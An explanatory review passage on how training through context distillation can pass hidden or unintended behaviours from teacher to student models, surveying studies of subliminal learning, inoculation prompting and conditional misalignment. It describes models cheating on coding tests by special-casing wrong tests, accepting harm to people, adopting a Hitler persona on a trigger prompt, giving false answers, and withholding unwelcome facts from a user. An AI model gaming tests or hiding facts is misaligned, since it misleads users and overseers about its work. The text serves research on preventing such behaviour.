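This can also happen when the teacher and student start from different models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when that served its objective and another copy to avoid it. Both copies answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained students from other model families, each on one teacher's answers, and tested them on management scenarios in which the most effective action risked hurting someone. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful action 52% of the time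 after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 2% of the positions in the answers, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those tokens out of the loss reduced Granite's gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points. The students still differed when a third model reworded the answers. The effect was less consistent with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite showed little of it with those teachers.

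### Honest answers that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested something closer to context distillation as developers use it. They had GPT-4o-mini write short programs and showed it a few tests for each, one of which was wrong. For a function that finds the largest of three numbers, the wrong test might give 10 as the correct answer when the largest is 30. The only way to pass that test is to cheat by writing a special case for that input.

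The system prompt included an instruction to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution", and with it the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and then used a judge model and their own reading to remove any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples, all with honest programs.

They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than it had before training. When they kept the prompt during training, the model cheated less, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

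The likely cause is in the reasoning traces, which the researchers had not filtered. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it notices the faulty test for the largest of three numbers and plans to satisfy it by returning the first number in certain cases, but then writes a program that correctly returns the largest. A student trained on this trace without the prompt learns to think about satisfying the tests when nobody has asked it to, and it may act on that thought on other problems.

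Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Training made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. Every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it. Since hidden signals transfer poorly between different models, this suggests that the readable content of the traces caused much of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

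The obvious next test is to train on the programs alone, without the traces. The researchers agreed with commenters that this test would be valuable, but did not report running it. They also saw the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. In deliberative alignment, the judge reads the traces when it selects examples, which should catch open plans to cheat. However, seven of the ten traces that the researchers picked at random looked innocent, so a judge might pass most of them.

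### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can also change the prompt to stop a model from learning something. If useful training answers also contain a bad habit, developers can add a prompt asking for the habit during training and remove the prompt afterwards. The student then shows the habit less than if it had trained without it. Two groups published this method in October 2025 as inoculation prompting. The protective prompt that Jose and Stastny could not replace with documents was an inoculation prompt.

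In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered later questions in English but still often in capitals. They also found early signs that a suitable prompt can block subliminal learning.

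Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a Qwen model on programs that all cheated on their tests. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without that request. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

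A small calculation shows how this relates to context distillation. Let q be the share of training answers that show a behaviour, and p the rate at which the model already shows it under the training prompt. If a single adjustable number in the model controls the behaviour, the first training update changes that number in proportion to

q − p

Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time normally and 28% of the time with a prompt that invites cheating. If the model writes answers with the prompt and trains on them without it, q − p is 28 − 5, or +23 points, and the model learns to cheat more. If the prompt is present at both stages, the difference is zero. If the model writes answers without the prompt and trains on them with it, the difference is −23 points, and the model learns to cheat less. Wichers and colleagues propose this last arrangement for reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues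 call switching prompts this way re-contextualization.

The same calculation fits their result. None of the training programs cheated, so q was zero for cheating and the update lowered its rate. But half of the traces mentioned the tests, probably a far larger share than without the prompt, so the update made the model mention them more often.

| Prompt when the answers were written | Prompt during training | Result with neither prompt |
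|---|---|---|
| Principles | None | Closer to the principles (ordinary context distillation) |
| Invites cheating, then only honest answers kept | None | More cheating (Azarbal and colleagues) |
| Invites cheating, then only honest answers kept | Invites cheating | Less cheating (Azarbal and colleagues) |
| None, existing answers that cheat | None | More cheating (Wichers and colleagues) |
| None, existing answers that cheat | Asks for cheating | Less cheating than without the prompt (Wichers and colleagues) |
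| None | Invites cheating | Less cheating expected (Wichers and colleagues' proposal) |

If this explanation is right, prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four comparisons. Tan and colleagues tested a prompt that the model could understand only if it had been taught an invented fact, and the prompt protected the model only after it had learned that fact.

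This explanation is incomplete. On the Qwen model, none of the protective prompts produced any cheating before training, so p was about zero with or without them, yet they still helped. The model may instead have learned to cheat only when the prompt asks for it, in which case such a prompt could still bring out the behaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found good evidence that a model can learn things its answers do not show. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless examples. The model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those answers. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when the researchers put that prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt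 any unexpected characters" often brought out the persona.

On-policy training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When given that prompt again, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers, similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Including reasoning traces in the training data also helped.

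Researchers are trying to make these triggers narrower or easier to find. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the protective prompt only on examples that contain the bad behaviour, and pairs clean examples with neutral, unrelated and opposite prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing the prompt with adapters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best bring back the behaviour produce activations similar to those of the original training prompt. This similarity could help developers choose which prompts to test.

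### When the teacher misreads a principle

A developer who distils principles relies on the teacher to interpret them, and the student learns from that interpretation. Suppose one principle is to respect people's right to make their own decisions, and the teacher takes this as a reason not to raise unwelcome facts. A user pastes in an employment contract and asks for a resignation letter. Under the contract, anyone who leaves before March loses their bonus. The teacher writes an excellent letter but doesn't mention the bonus.

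A filter that removes harmful or badly written answers would keep this letter, and so would consistency filtering. A judge model that interprets the principle the same way might even score it higher than a letter with a warning. After training on many such examples, the student would have learned to withhold bad news, though no single answer looks wrong.

No published experiment seems to have planted a misreading in the teacher and measured how much of it the student copies. The closest evidence comes from tasks with known answers. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a teacher scoring a student's attempts sometimes pushes it away from a correct solution or towards a wrong one. They discard attempts where the teacher's overall score disagrees with whether the answer was right. To do the same for principles, a developer would need people to decide the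 doubtful cases, or at least a judge that does not share the teacher's interpretation.

A different judge could bring in its own biases. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave judges a trait, by prompt or by training, and used their scores as the reward in 48 experiments. The student acquired the judge's trait in some experiments, but others did not establish any transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. A test for one particular misreading could therefore miss a related one.

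A misreading of the principles is easier to find before distillation, while they are still in the prompt. A developer can give the teacher borderline cases, ask which principle applies and why, and compare its reasoning with their wording. In the resignation example, asking the teacher whether it should have mentioned the bonus would probably reveal the problem faster than reading many polished letters.
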